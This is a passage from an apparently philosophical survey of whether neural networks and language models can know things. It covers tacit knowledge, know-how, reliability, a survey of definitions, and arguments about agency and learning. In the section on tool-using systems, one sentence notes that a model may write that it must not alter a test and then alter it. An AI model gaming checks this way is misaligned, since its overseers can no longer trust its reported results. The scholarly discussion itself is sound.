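Even a complete success would leave open whether "knowledge" is the right word. Critics of tacit knowledge say that a person who knows the capital of France must have the concept of a capital, while a speaker can tacitly know a rule of grammar without the concepts needed to state it. They also object that beliefs are available for many purposes, whereas tacit states tend to operate in only one kind of task. Budding mentions both objections but sets them aside, claiming only that tacit knowledge causally explains behaviour.

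Another problem is that Davies's constraints don't require truth. After Meng and colleagues edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still has one mechanism behind all its answers about the tower, so it meets the constraints as well as it did before. It would then tacitly "know" a falsehood, which is not knowledge in the ordinary sense. This problem hardly arises for grammar, because the rules a speaker follows largely settle what is correct in that speaker's language. A defender could add that the rule must be true. The resulting account is closer to knowledge, but it still has to deal with luck, since a model trained on a single careless guidebook could have a perfectly systematic mechanism that happens to produce the right city.

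"Tacit knowledge" also has an older and more demanding sense, from Michael Polanyi, which covers what skilled people grasp but cannot put into words. Thalmann argues that networks lack tacit knowledge in this sense because optimisation, not intention, holds their representations together and because they have no body through which to take in the world. Thalmann adds that a system does not have tacit knowledge merely because people cannot understand how it works. Budding can agree, since her constraints are about a mechanism that researchers may in time find and describe.

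### Instrumental knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have. They suggest that the structure of tasks links the two. A model that produces suitable text has probably picked up how the task is organised, and that organisation may reflect real things and the causes that connect them.

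A model that gives directions around a city could do well by reproducing routes that people often describe, and this would be a real ability. If it has also formed something like a map, it can find a way round when a street closes. The map is a better candidate for worldly knowledge, because it corresponds to the city itself as well as to what people write about it. Worldly knowledge is therefore a matter of degree, since a map may cover some districts and leave out others. In 2025 Paul extended the project to a taxonomy of knowledge in systems ranging from worms to language models, which allows us to say that a system knows in one way but not in another.

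Generalisation matters to this account in two ways. An ability to give directions covers routes that nobody has asked for before, so a stored list of answers would hardly qualify. The obvious way to test whether a model has a map is to change the task and see whether it still performs well. Goddu, Noë and Thompson dispute that the account can do without agency. In *LLMs don't know anything*, they reply that it treats language models as agents when they are only models.

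### Know-how without a rationale

In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Donald Gillies argues that neural networks have know-how by comparing them with skilled people. Networks classify images, transcribe handwriting, translate and play Go at or near the human level, and when people do these things we say that they know how. Nobody can read the rules off a network's weights, but that is no reason to deny it know-how, because people often cannot explain their skills either. Ryle's example is a wit who makes good jokes but has no recipe for them. In the 1970s, engineers who tried to write down the rules that experts follow found that many experts could not state any.

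Gillies also thinks that claims to know-how are easy to check. If we doubt that ten-year-old Francesca knows how to speak Italian, we talk to her in Italian. Conversation is a good test because it requires her to generalise, although Gillies does not put it that way. She cannot have prepared every reply, and a child who had learned twenty sentences by heart would soon fail.

The test gives a less clear result for networks. Gillies mentions a network that mistook a picture of an elephant for a car after someone changed a few pixels, too slightly for people to see. Human experts fail too. The gymnast Simone Biles lost her sense of position in the air at the Tokyo Olympics. But she recovered, while a frozen network will make the same mistake whenever it is given the same altered picture. It seems better to say that the network knows how to recognise elephants within certain limits than to treat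 the mistake as a lapse.

Ryle himself required more than good performance for intelligence. In *The Concept of Mind*, he notes that a well-regulated clock keeps good time without being intelligent. He contrasts habits, in which each performance copies the one before, with intelligent practices, in which earlier performances modify later ones because the agent is still learning. AlphaGo Zero roughly fit this description of intelligent practice while it trained, but the finished program does not. Gillies can keep his conclusion if he takes from Ryle only the point that skill does not require stated rules, but he then needs another reason to distinguish the network from the clock. The natural reason is the range of new situations the network can deal with.

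According to Gillies, networks mostly cannot supply "knowledge with a rationale", which places a result within a wider theory. He borrows an example from Leibniz. The peoples of the ancient Mediterranean had overwhelming evidence for the rule that day and night alternate within every twenty-four hours, but later travellers found that it was false on the Arctic islands of Nova Zembla. Astronomy explains why the rule holds in Rome and where it fails. It also allows observations of tides and pendulums, which had seemed unrelated, to support the corrected rule. In machine learning terms, the ancient rule fitted all its data but failed under distribution shift, and a rationale would have warned people of this in advance.

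Gillies doubts that a network can offer such a rationale when its result depends on the joint effect of many weights, such as the 60 million in the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. He allows, however, that methods for explaining networks have had some success and that the people who assemble the training data may understand parts of the result. He takes the second point from Emily Sullivan, who discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicted illnesses from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests carried little information. They could suspect this because they knew how the records had been produced, so the rationale was theirs and not the network's.

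Gillies asks what kind of knowledge deep learning produces, which leaves his whole argument ambiguous. A network might produce knowledge for the people who use it without having any itself, as a telescope does. The comparison with the wit and with Francesca suggests that he attributes know-how to the network, but it establishes only that the performances are alike.

*Neural Nets as a Model of "Knowing How"* (Easwaran 2025) is more explicit about this. In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the intellectualist view of know-how by appealing to the grammar and meaning of English. Easwaran does not contest this as a claim about English, but asks which concepts similar to those we use for people also apply usefully to animals, groups and machines. A useful concept of knowing how has applied to neural networks for decades. A useful concept of knowing-that did not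 apply to them before large language models, and Easwaran thinks it is still unclear whether it does now. On this proposal, knowing-that is a special, refined kind of knowing how, in people as well. The distinction is roughly like the one the psychologist Daniel Kahneman draws between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking.

Easwaran's proposal makes the question about networks easier to answer by changing it. If Stanley and Williamson are right about English, the sentence "AlphaGo Zero knows how to play Go" is literally true only if the program knows some fact about how to play. Easwaran's concept can apply whether or not the program knows such a fact. He recommends that epistemologists use this concept, and the merit of the recommendation depends on what the concept explains. McCarthy's thermostat shows that usefulness alone is an easy test to pass, so the concept would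 have to pick out something narrower. A skill that carries over to new cases is again an obvious candidate.

### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge also makes it possible to attribute one kind of knowledge to a network and not another, without giving up beliefs. In the passage Gillies quotes, animal knowledge requires little or no reflection, while reflective knowledge includes understanding how the belief fits into a wider whole and how it came about. Jun Otsuka (2023) finds it hard to deny that deep learning models already have some form of animal knowledge, and leaves open whether they have or will acquire the reflective kind. Gillies thinks the label "animal" fits badly, because chess and the piano are human pursuits, and so prefers the term "know-how".

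The standard for animal knowledge is reliability. A network's response to a photograph can count as animal knowledge if responses formed in that way are usually correct, including responses to photographs that were not in its training data. This account therefore requires generalisation, at least within a range, but it is difficult to say which range. A language model may be right about nearly all capital cities and wrong about many minor treaties. The process behind its answer about Paris is reliable if we classify it as answering questions about capitals, but less reliable if we classify it as answering questions about politics. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It also affects theories of human knowledge, but people at least have separate faculties, such as sight and memory, that suggest where to draw the lines.

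In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Angjelin Hila holds that language models are fairly reliable at passing on information that people have already established. Hila argues that this reliability makes a source trustworthy but does not produce knowledge. To know a claim, one must understand the basis on which it counts as true or, failing that, consistently check the reliability of its source. Hila adds that rational agents have a duty to apply these standards in the areas where they are competent.

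A small child who sees that the cat is on the sofa does not meet this standard, so anyone who thinks the child knows where the cat is has a reason to resist it. Where the standard does apply, it reintroduces the requirement of agency, since only an agent can have a duty. Generalisation could not help a network to meet the standard, because a model could answer every question correctly, on any subject, without grasping why its answers are right.

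### Whether knowledge needs conscious experience

Some people deny that networks know anything because they suppose that networks have no conscious experience. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that the traditional analysis of knowledge does not support this view. None of its conditions mentions conscious experience, even when a further condition is added to exclude the accidentally true beliefs in Gettier's cases. It follows that a "zombie", an imaginary being that functions as a person does but feels nothing, could know things, and so could an AI system. People who find this unacceptable have to change the analysis.

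The argument removes one obstacle but does little to show whether any actual network meets the remaining conditions. A critic can also easily keep the experience requirement without changing the traditional analysis, by holding that nothing without experience can really believe anything. This reply needs an independent defence, however, because most of what a person believes at any moment, for instance that Berlin is in Germany, is not in that person's conscious mind. Generalisation plays no part in the argument about experience. It could matter only through justification, if a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process.

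### Five definitions applied to language models

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature, translated each into a condition on language models, and asked respondents to rate each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5. They did not defend one account. The table gives the figures they report in their text, counting ratings of 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

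| Definition, and the philosopher behind it | Condition on a language model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | The claim is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | The claim is true, the model believes it, and a rationale for it can be recovered | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
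| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | The claim is true, and the model believes it from a cause "motivated only by truthfulness" | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Successful prediction (J. L. Austin) | The model believes the claim, and its relevant consequences are probably correct too | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

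Defining knowledge as true belief requires an extreme form of generalisation. On this definition, believing a claim requires correct beliefs about everything it implies, and most claims have unlimited implications. No human could meet this standard, since nobody who believes the axioms of arithmetic believes all the theorems. Austin's definition requires a more limited form of generalisation. A model that knows which team Lionel Messi plays for should also get his league and country of residence right, but it need not have beliefs about anything remote from football. Llama-3's contradictory answers about the platypus ruled out knowledge on the first definition, but Fierro and colleagues did not count them against knowledge on Austin's, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true most of the time.

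Justified true belief requires much less, since one claim with one sound rationale is enough even if the model is hopeless on related claims. The definition by intellectual virtue depends on why the model gives its answer. To test it, Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing, or for signs that the model separates reliable from unreliable training texts. Like Budding's, these are tests of internal structure, and a high score on new questions could not replace them.

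The ratings should be interpreted cautiously. About 53 of the 105 respondents were philosophers and 38 were computer scientists, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. Even if each group were a random sample, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 to 16 percentage points. The questionnaire also left out the demanding part of the true-belief definition, that the knower must believe everything that follows. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of Austin's view put some respondents off.

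The rejection of Williamson's definition matters most for Nagel, who shares his view that knowledge is a factive mental state. But the version of the definition adapted for models drops the requirement that what is known be true. It counts a claim as known whenever the claim is in the model's knowledge bank, which may contain falsehoods. Fierro and colleagues remark that, on one reading, the model knows whatever it says. Williamson and Nagel would also reject that result, so the 84% of philosophers who disagreed may have been objecting to the adaptation rather than to Williamson's own definition.

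Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists said that non-human entities cannot know things. Both groups were more divided on whether the same definition of knowledge should cover humans and non-humans. Among the philosophers, 33% wanted a different definition for non-humans and 30% wanted the same one. Among the computer scientists, 44% wanted a different definition and 34% wanted the same one. When asked whether language models could know things in theory, 33% of the philosophers and 21% of the computer scientists said no.

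The definition that philosophers liked best is also the hardest to separate from agency. Zagzebski describes virtues as properties of persons, and an act of virtue as one that imitates what virtuous persons do and succeeds for that reason. The condition for language models doesn't mention persons, but it still requires a cause inside the network to be "motivated" by truthfulness, which is possible only if the network has motives.

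## The argument that networks are models and not agents

Like Zagzebski, Goddu and colleagues hold that only agents can know things, and they add that language models are not agents. If they are right, language models know nothing, however well they generalise or learn.

### Why knowledge might need an agent

One reason to reserve knowledge for agents is that knowledge guides action. Ana's knowledge that a bridge is closed explains why she drives another way. A road sign announcing the closure carries the same information but doesn't act on it. Yet knowledge doesn't always lead to action. A paralysed patient who cannot speak may still know what day it is. So the most we can require of a knower is that it be able to use what it knows, if only in thought.

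Philosophers also connect knowledge with credit. An archer who hits the target through skill deserves credit for the hit, and on Sosa's view a belief that is true because the believer is competent is a success of the same kind. It seems that only someone who does something can earn credit. But a person can know something even when someone else deserves most of the credit, as when a visitor learns where the station is by asking a stranger.

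Edward Craig also argued in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. This supports limiting knowledge to agents only if informants differ from other sources of information, since people rely on thermometers too. Craig thinks they do differ. People can learn a tree's age from its rings, but the tree does not tell them its age. A human informant can work out what the questioner needs, and others can blame her if she lies. A chatbot often gives a suitable answer, but nobody can hold it responsible in the same way.

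### Knowing a fact as knowing how to act on it

In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington make the link with action part of knowledge itself. On their view, neurocognitive practicalism, to know a fact P is to know how to represent P, ground that representation in the fact, use it to guide action when needed and store traces of it. Like Easwaran, they reverse the intellectualist view and treat knowledge of facts as a kind of know-how.

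The representations they have in mind are systems of internal states whose function is to have five features:

1. The relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent.
2. The states carry information, which means that a state raises the probability that something is the case.
3. Signals from the things represented can activate the states.
4. Some states can also be active without such signals, as in memory.
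5. Because of the other four features, the states can guide action towards the things represented.

Carrying information about something is a weaker condition than knowing it. Suppose a mouse is near an owl one time in ten, and a cell in the owl's brain fires on 90% of those occasions and on 10% of the others. When the cell fires, the probability that a mouse is nearby rises from 10% to 50%. The cell carries information about mice even though half its firings are false alarms. Knowledge must also be grounded in the fact, and in a false alarm there is no mouse for the firing to be grounded in.

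Piccinini and Hetherington rely on experiments to argue that certain brain states guide action. When magnetic pulses disable these states, or injury destroys them, behaviour towards the corresponding things suffers. Stimulating the states also changes behaviour.

The content of a representation must also be original, meaning that the system acquires it on its own. Users assign derivative content, as when people decide what a map symbol stands for. Animals acquire some original content through evolution and some by learning, with constant feedback from their bodies and surroundings. An animal born with a suitable representation could therefore know something without having learned it, so this account does not support the premise that a knower needs a generalised capacity to learn.

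Piccinini and Hetherington discuss the basic knowledge that most animals have, so applying their account to networks extends it. AlphaGo Zero fits the account fairly well. Its internal states respond to the position on the board, its search considers positions that are not on the board, and the result of that search guides its moves. It also developed these states through its own play. FaceNet is a weaker candidate because people supplied the names and because it does not act on its verdicts. Language models are the hardest case because human writers had already given meaning to the words in the models' training texts. Whether the models have only borrowed that meaning depends partly on whether they do anything with it.

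### Maps, abacuses and language models

Goddu and colleagues compare language models with maps and abacuses. A map is a tool, so it neither knows the way home nor is ignorant of it. The people who make and use the map have the knowledge. Language models, they argue, likewise perform our tasks and have none of their own. They add that it would be even better to say that such models do nothing at all.

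Yildirim and Paul admitted that it takes a "leap of faith" to think that language models could acquire causal abstractions of the world. Goddu and colleagues reply that it takes three leaps. The first is to suppose that a model of something could become the thing it models. They call ChatGPT a "pretend subject" that real subjects designed to seem like one of themselves. The second is to suppose that detecting statistical patterns and generating text could produce causal knowledge of how a task works. The third is to treat language models as agents.

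The comparison with maps is not decisive, because being someone's tool does not rule out knowledge. A sniffer dog at an airport also performs someone else's task, since only its handler cares about smuggling, yet the dog knows which suitcase smells of the drug. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting a treat. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on whether a language model has purposes, and the comparison with maps then adds little.

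Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They criticise sceptics who dismiss such a system as "just" one thing or another. Their argument starts from observations of ChatGPT and infers the structure of its mind from assumptions about how mental capacities are connected. If it answers a question, for example, it presumably understood the question. Goddu and colleagues would reject the starting point because, on their view, ChatGPT does not answer questions itself but produces text that people use as answers. The two sides therefore disagree first about how to describe the evidence, and then about what follows from it.

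### Prediction and causes

Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists normally use it for what people and other animals learn from the effects of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. Such knowledge supports intervention, because the rat can press the lever when it wants food. By contrast, someone who repeatedly watches lights on a wall change from green to yellow to red can predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would change them. Goddu and colleagues cite evidence that children develop the concept of a cause from their own and other people's goal-directed actions.

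A barometer illustrates the difference in numbers. Suppose storms follow on 20% of all days but on 90% of the days when the needle is low. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability of a storm when someone pushes the needle down is written with "do":

P(storm | low) = 0.9, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.2

Pushing a barometer's needle down does not affect the weather. An observer who has only seen needles and storms knows how likely a storm is when the needle is low, but the same observations would fit a world in which low needles caused storms. To tell the two worlds apart, the observer needs an experiment or further assumptions.

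This is a sound point about bare observation, but language models learn from texts that include reports of experiments, such as what happened when people tampered with barometers. A student who has never touched a barometer can learn from such a report that the needle does not cause storms. Goddu and colleagues might say that the student understands the report only because she has made things happen elsewhere. The developmental evidence makes this plausible for humans, but it does not rule out other ways of acquiring the concept.

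The objection also does not apply to every network. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own moves, which is close to what psychologists mean by instrumental learning. And even if language models lack causal knowledge, it does not follow that they know nothing. A person can know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing how to change the capital. The claim in the reply's title, *LLMs don't know anything*, therefore depends on the third leap, the denial of agency.

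Yildirim and Paul have an answer to that charge in their original paper. A model can have the abilities that make up instrumental knowledge whether or not it has aims of its own. Yildirim and Paul also describe worldly knowledge as what "human agents" exhibit, and ask how far the knowledge of language models resembles it. They can therefore agree that language models are not agents and still grant them instrumental knowledge. The remaining dispute is whether such abilities deserve the name "knowledge" when they serve someone else's purposes. Yildirim and Paul count them as knowledge by stipulation, so their definition will not persuade anyone who accepts premise 1.

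### Living things and algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues on biological grounds that programs are not agents. A living cell continually makes its own parts. It produces proteins and fats, assembles them into membranes and regulates what passes through. The cell's first goal is to keep this process going, and nobody gave it that goal. To stay alive it must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. For Jaeger, an agent is a system that maintains itself in this way and acts on its own behalf. A program's goals ultimately come from the people who wrote it, selected its data or set its objective, even though it may choose among tasks without supervision.

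This definition does not require learning, which Jaeger lists among the marks of general intelligence, together with abilities such as reasoning, common sense and setting one's own goals. Agency requires no thought or intention either, and evolution can supply the behaviour that keeps an organism alive. A bacterium is therefore an agent even if it never learns. Anyone who uses Jaeger's account to defend premise 1 has to give up premise 2 or add a requirement that excludes bacteria.

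Jaeger also holds that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity because they exist in a "small world" in which every problem is already well defined. *Transforming Agency* reports results that seem to count against this. Language models can explain jokes, and researchers have declared obsolete the Winograd schema challenge, which tests common sense with ambiguous sentences. Jaeger can call such performance mimicry, since he allows that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks. But if mimicry can be arbitrarily good, tests of performance can neither refute nor support his view, which must then depend on the definition of agency.

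That definition is a reasonable way to mark off living things, but it is less clear why knowledge should depend on meeting it. Suppose engineers gradually replaced a surgeon's organs with devices that the engineers had to maintain. Her body would do less and less to produce itself, but she would not know any less anatomy. Jaeger could answer that her brain is still alive, or that she acquired her knowledge as a living being. Neither answer explains how making one's own parts contributes to knowing anatomy.

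*Transforming Agency* reaches a similar verdict in more detail. It draws on embodied theories of mind and tests language models against three conditions. An agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and continuing source of its interaction with its surroundings. Language models fail the first two and partly fail the third. Learning is again not listed, though it bears on the first condition. A frozen network's conversations do not change its weights, so the network is not directly affected by what it does. If it kept learning in use, its activity would change it, but it would still be far from producing itself.

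Unlike Goddu and colleagues, *Transforming Agency* treats a language model as more than an ordinary tool. It describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", an automaton that can take part in real conversations although it has no purposes. When people work with such a system, the combination can come closer to forming intentions than any earlier technology did. Noller (2025) likewise treats language models as parts of extended human sense-making, rather than as artificial agents or mere instruments. On this view, it may be more accurate to attribute knowledge to a person working with a model than to the model. This would explain why it seems right to speak of a chatbot's knowledge when using one, even if the chatbot itself doesn't know anything.

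### Chatbots that do not act on what they say

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that chatbots have knowledge in a pragmatic sense, in which textbooks also contain knowledge. He refers to Karl Popper's idea that theories and arguments exist in books apart from anyone who knows them. Premise 1 is false of knowledge in this sense. But Broersen doubts that chatbots believe anything, because he thinks believing involves committing oneself to a claim under uncertainty. He also denies that what chatbots say about the world guides what they do.

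Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite the rules, including some that many amateurs have never heard of. It also plays fairly well until it makes an illegal move. Broersen explains that its statements about the rules continue patterns in texts about the rules, while its moves continue patterns in records of games. The two usually agree because the people who wrote the texts and played the games knew the rules. In his terms, the knowledge and the behaviour are correlated through a common cause, and neither causes the other inside the chatbot.

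More training would make the illegal moves rarer, but Broersen thinks it would only hide the problem. He imagines training a model on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but discuss games that follow the correct rules. The model would learn both patterns, so it would play correctly but describe the game incorrectly, and nothing inside it would register the conflict.

The thought experiment shows that next-word training can produce a divided model, but not that models trained on ordinary texts are divided. In ordinary texts, people who explain a rule usually go on to obey it, so a model that uses the statement of the rule to predict the moves will have a lower loss than one that ignores it. Training therefore has some tendency to build the connection that Broersen says is missing. People can also be divided in this way. Many English speakers sincerely repeat the rule against ending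 a sentence with a preposition and break it a moment later.

A better test would be to edit a model so that its statements about the knight's move change, as Meng and colleagues did with statements about landmarks, and check whether its play changes too. If its play does not change, that would be good evidence for Broersen's view of that model. An illegal move alone is weaker evidence, since a person who knows the rules may also make one after losing track of the position.

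Broersen replies to the comparison with people by describing what happens when someone points out that a person has contradicted herself. She gives a reason or an excuse and then changes either her behaviour or her opinion. A chatbot apologises because its makers trained it to, and may repeat the mistake in the next sentence. For Broersen, then, an agent's behaviour must depend on its knowledge, and the agent must have some way to restore consistency when the two conflict. Revising an opinion is a modest form of learning that does not require the ability to acquire new skills across many kinds of task. An agent does not have to choose its own goals either. Broersen counts the knowledge-based systems of earlier AI research as agents, although programmers gave them their goals.

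Broersen thinks that later training can widen the gap. When human raters reward polite answers, the chatbot gets its manners from the raters but its opinions about manners from the texts it was trained on. However, he concedes in a footnote that a chatbot's behaviour does depend on the declarative information in a prompt's instructions, although he thinks this creates further possibilities of conflict. The concession matters because many newer systems work by repeatedly supplying a model with written information.

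### Systems that pursue tasks with tools

Engineers often call such systems "agents". Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, notes that "agent" in "language agent" mostly refers to how far a language model is connected to an outside environment, such as a web browser or a robot. We therefore can't tell from the name whether these systems are agents in the philosophical sense, but how they work is relevant to that question.

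Suppose a user asks a tool-using system to find out why a program crashes. The surrounding software gives the language model the request and a record of everything done so far. The model produces a command, perhaps to run the program. The software carries it out and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to produce the next command. If an error message shows that a file is missing, the next command may create the file and the one after that may run the program again. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, launched in 2025, is built along these lines, and tool-using systems of 2025 and 2026 can continue through many steps without a new request.

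It is hard to maintain that a system does nothing when it changes a program, observes what happens and changes it again. Its ability to test whether one thing causes another also weakens the objection about prediction. If it removes a line of code and the crash stops, it has evidence that it could not get just by observing crashes. This evidence about one program does not amount to a general understanding of causes, and it may be lost with the record when the task ends.

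The loop also provides at least part of the connection between stated information and behaviour that Broersen looks for. A line in the record about a missing file leads the model to issue a command to create the file, and a tester can change the line to see whether the command changes. The model's own plans enter the record in the same way, but it may still write that it must not alter a test and then alter it. Researchers have to measure whether a given system acts on its plans, and can't assume a disconnect just because the model learned by predicting text.

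*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward treats this as essentially equivalent to saying that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. The equivalence is doubtful, since it is useful to describe McCarthy's thermostat in this way even though it has only one narrow response. Robust adaptation is the better test. A chess program adapts only within chess, and a language model may change its behaviour because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt. Ward notes that access to tools and training with rewards can help language models pursue goals for longer. However, a system that repairs programs for hours but abandons its goal when the user rewords the request would still do badly on Ward's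 condition. The condition does not mention learning, although adapting in many environments may require it.

Tool use does little to answer the biological objections. A system that repairs a program starts many steps that nobody individually requested, which partly meets the condition in *Transforming Agency* about being a source of interaction. But the user set the task, and other people maintain the computers it runs on. The system has no needs, so nothing is at stake for it if the repair fails. An engineer could give it the goal of keeping its own server running, but Jaeger would still say that the goal came from outside, however skilfully the system pursued it.

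Whether the missing needs matter for knowledge is a separate question. Goddu and colleagues say that a language model's answers are true and relevant only by our standards. They are right about relevance, since the user decides which program is worth repairing, but wrong about truth, since whether the missing file caused the crash does not depend on what anyone wants. A system that has found the cause, represents it correctly and uses the representation to stop the crash meets most of Piccinini and Hetherington's conditions. The remaining doubt is whether the representation's meaning is the system's own or comes only from the people who use the system. Those who think that only a being with needs can have meanings of its own will deny that the system knows why the program crashed. But they need an argument for that view of meaning, and the fact that living things have needs is not enough.

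If such a system does know something, the knowledge may not belong to the network, because the record and the software that carries out commands are as much a part of the loop as the language model, just as search was part of how AlphaGo Zero played. A language model with no record of a task and no means of acting is closer to what Goddu and colleagues had in mind, and FaceNet is closer still.

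## Whether the agency that knowledge needs requires a generalised capacity to learn

Premise 2 of the argument from agency is that the agency required for knowledge includes a generalised capacity to learn new kinds of task, not just the ability to deal with new cases of a familiar one. Neither Jaeger's account of agency nor Ward's requires this capacity, so the premise needs separate support.

### A routine that breaks down

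A well-known story about a digger wasp seems to support the premise. Philosophy Now's *Wasps on Autopilot* quotes Dean Wooldridge's version, in which the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and repeats the seemingly prudent inspection. On one occasion she did this forty times.

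Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks thoughtful but is not. If the wasp knew that the burrow was clear, she would presumably use that knowledge the second time. Behaviour that suits the usual circumstances is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and we learn more by changing the circumstances.

The evidence for the story is poor. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the entomologist Henri Fabre, who observed the repetition in 1879, and follows later studies up to 1985. The results were always mixed, and the wasps do not normally repeat the inspection endlessly. A second inspection may be sensible, since whatever moved the cricket might also have entered the burrow.

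Even if the story were accurate, it would support only a weaker claim than premise 2. The wasp in the story keeps checking after checking has become pointless. A wasp that stopped after the third round would not have this fault, even if she could learn nothing unrelated to burrows. At most, then, the story shows that a knower must be able to adjust its behaviour within the activity its knowledge concerns.

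### Habits and skills

Ryle's contrast between habits and intelligent practices makes continued learning part of skill. Kasirzadeh and McGeer build on this contrast in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* to classify dispositions, which are properties that consist in how a thing would behave under certain conditions. A vase's fragility is an "object-centred" disposition. The vase did nothing to acquire it and stays fragile even if nobody ever touches it. A dog's disposition to sit on command is an ability, which the dog acquired through practice and feedback and will gradually lose if people stop giving the command.

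Abilities include both habits and skills, though the difference may be one of degree. Tying shoelaces is a habit, because it consists of much the same movements each time. Driving is a skill, because a competent driver needs little practice to cope with an unfamiliar car or a country where people drive on the other side of the road. Kasirzadeh and McGeer also distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. A dog that nearly always sits for its master but never for anyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a very robust one. Skills are much more robust than habits.

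Ryle called the exercises of a skill "indefinitely heterogeneous", and Kasirzadeh and McGeer find it incredible that a driver's brain could contain, at any one moment, the right response to every situation she might meet. They conclude that the robustness of a skill is spread out over time, meaning that the driver can handle so many situations because her brain keeps changing as she handles them. If they are right, and if knowing how to do something means having a skill in this sense, a system that has stopped learning does not know how to do anything.

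But a fixed structure can do more than this argument allows. The method of addition that children learn at school fits on a single page and gives the right answer for infinitely many pairs of numbers. AlphaGo Zero's finished network does not change during a game, yet it finds good moves in positions that no player has met before. So the variety of situations does not show that a system must keep changing. If the task itself changed, for example through a new rule for capturing stones, a frozen network would go on playing the old game, while a human player would soon adapt. The human's adaptability is an advantage, but someone can know how to play Go as it is now without being ready for every future version of it.

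Kasirzadeh and McGeer deny that rule-based programs have abilities in their sense. Their example is a chess program that does not adapt even when an opponent repeatedly beats it with the same strategy. They grant such abilities to systems trained by reinforcement learning, because these had to practise. A system that balances a pole has something like a habit, and one that plays Go has something closer to a skill. But they note that a trained network keeps its abilities without further practice. If its weights are frozen, it will keep falling for the same strategy, as the rule-based program does. The network acquires its ability as the dog does, but keeps it as the vase keeps its fragility. Kasirzadeh and McGeer place the abilities of advanced artificial systems in a third, "blended" category, and leave open whether such systems could respond to reasons as skilled people do.

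### Learning and ownership

The philosopher Fred Dretske connected learning with agency in another way. On his view, an action is behaviour governed by thought, and thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions that Dretske places on an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature of its environment.
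2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with that feature.

The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates the idea with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. The rat already has a perceptual state that indicates the light, but at first this state is not connected to pressing the bar. Conditioning connects the two because the state indicates the light. The state then has the function of indicating the light, and Dretske counts it as a belief or at least a "proto-belief". An engineer made the corresponding connection in a thermostat, so the reason for it was the engineer's, not the thermostat's.

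Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. One reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying, and it does seem to presuppose that they are not agents when it should explain why. He thinks it may help to add that an agent must be partly independent of what its designers knew. AlphaGo Zero is partly independent in this way, since its makers could not have told it about the corner variants it discovered.

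But Dretske's conditions require very little learning. The rat has to form only one connection, and would meet the conditions even if it could never form another. The conditions also concern the past, so a frozen network can meet them. Butlin argues that they are too easy to meet. Training gave AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda". The patterns have this effect because of the correlation, but AlexNet pursues no goal and is not naturally described as an agent.

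Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be capable of instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because of what they make possible later. Suppose a game offers two opening moves. One earns 1 point and ends the game, while the other earns nothing but allows a next move that earns 5 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second opening move is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, so a program trained by reinforcement learning will learn to choose it. AlexNet cannot learn anything like this because its output for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

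On this account, DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen pixels and the score, is an agent. DQN could learn many games one at a time, but it lost its ability to play one when its makers trained it on another. It was therefore an agent that could not accumulate competences. Butlin addresses only the minimum needed for agency, and a defender of premise 2 may say that knowledge needs a richer kind of agency. That may be true, but Dretske's argument gives no reason to think so.

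### Thoughts that recombine

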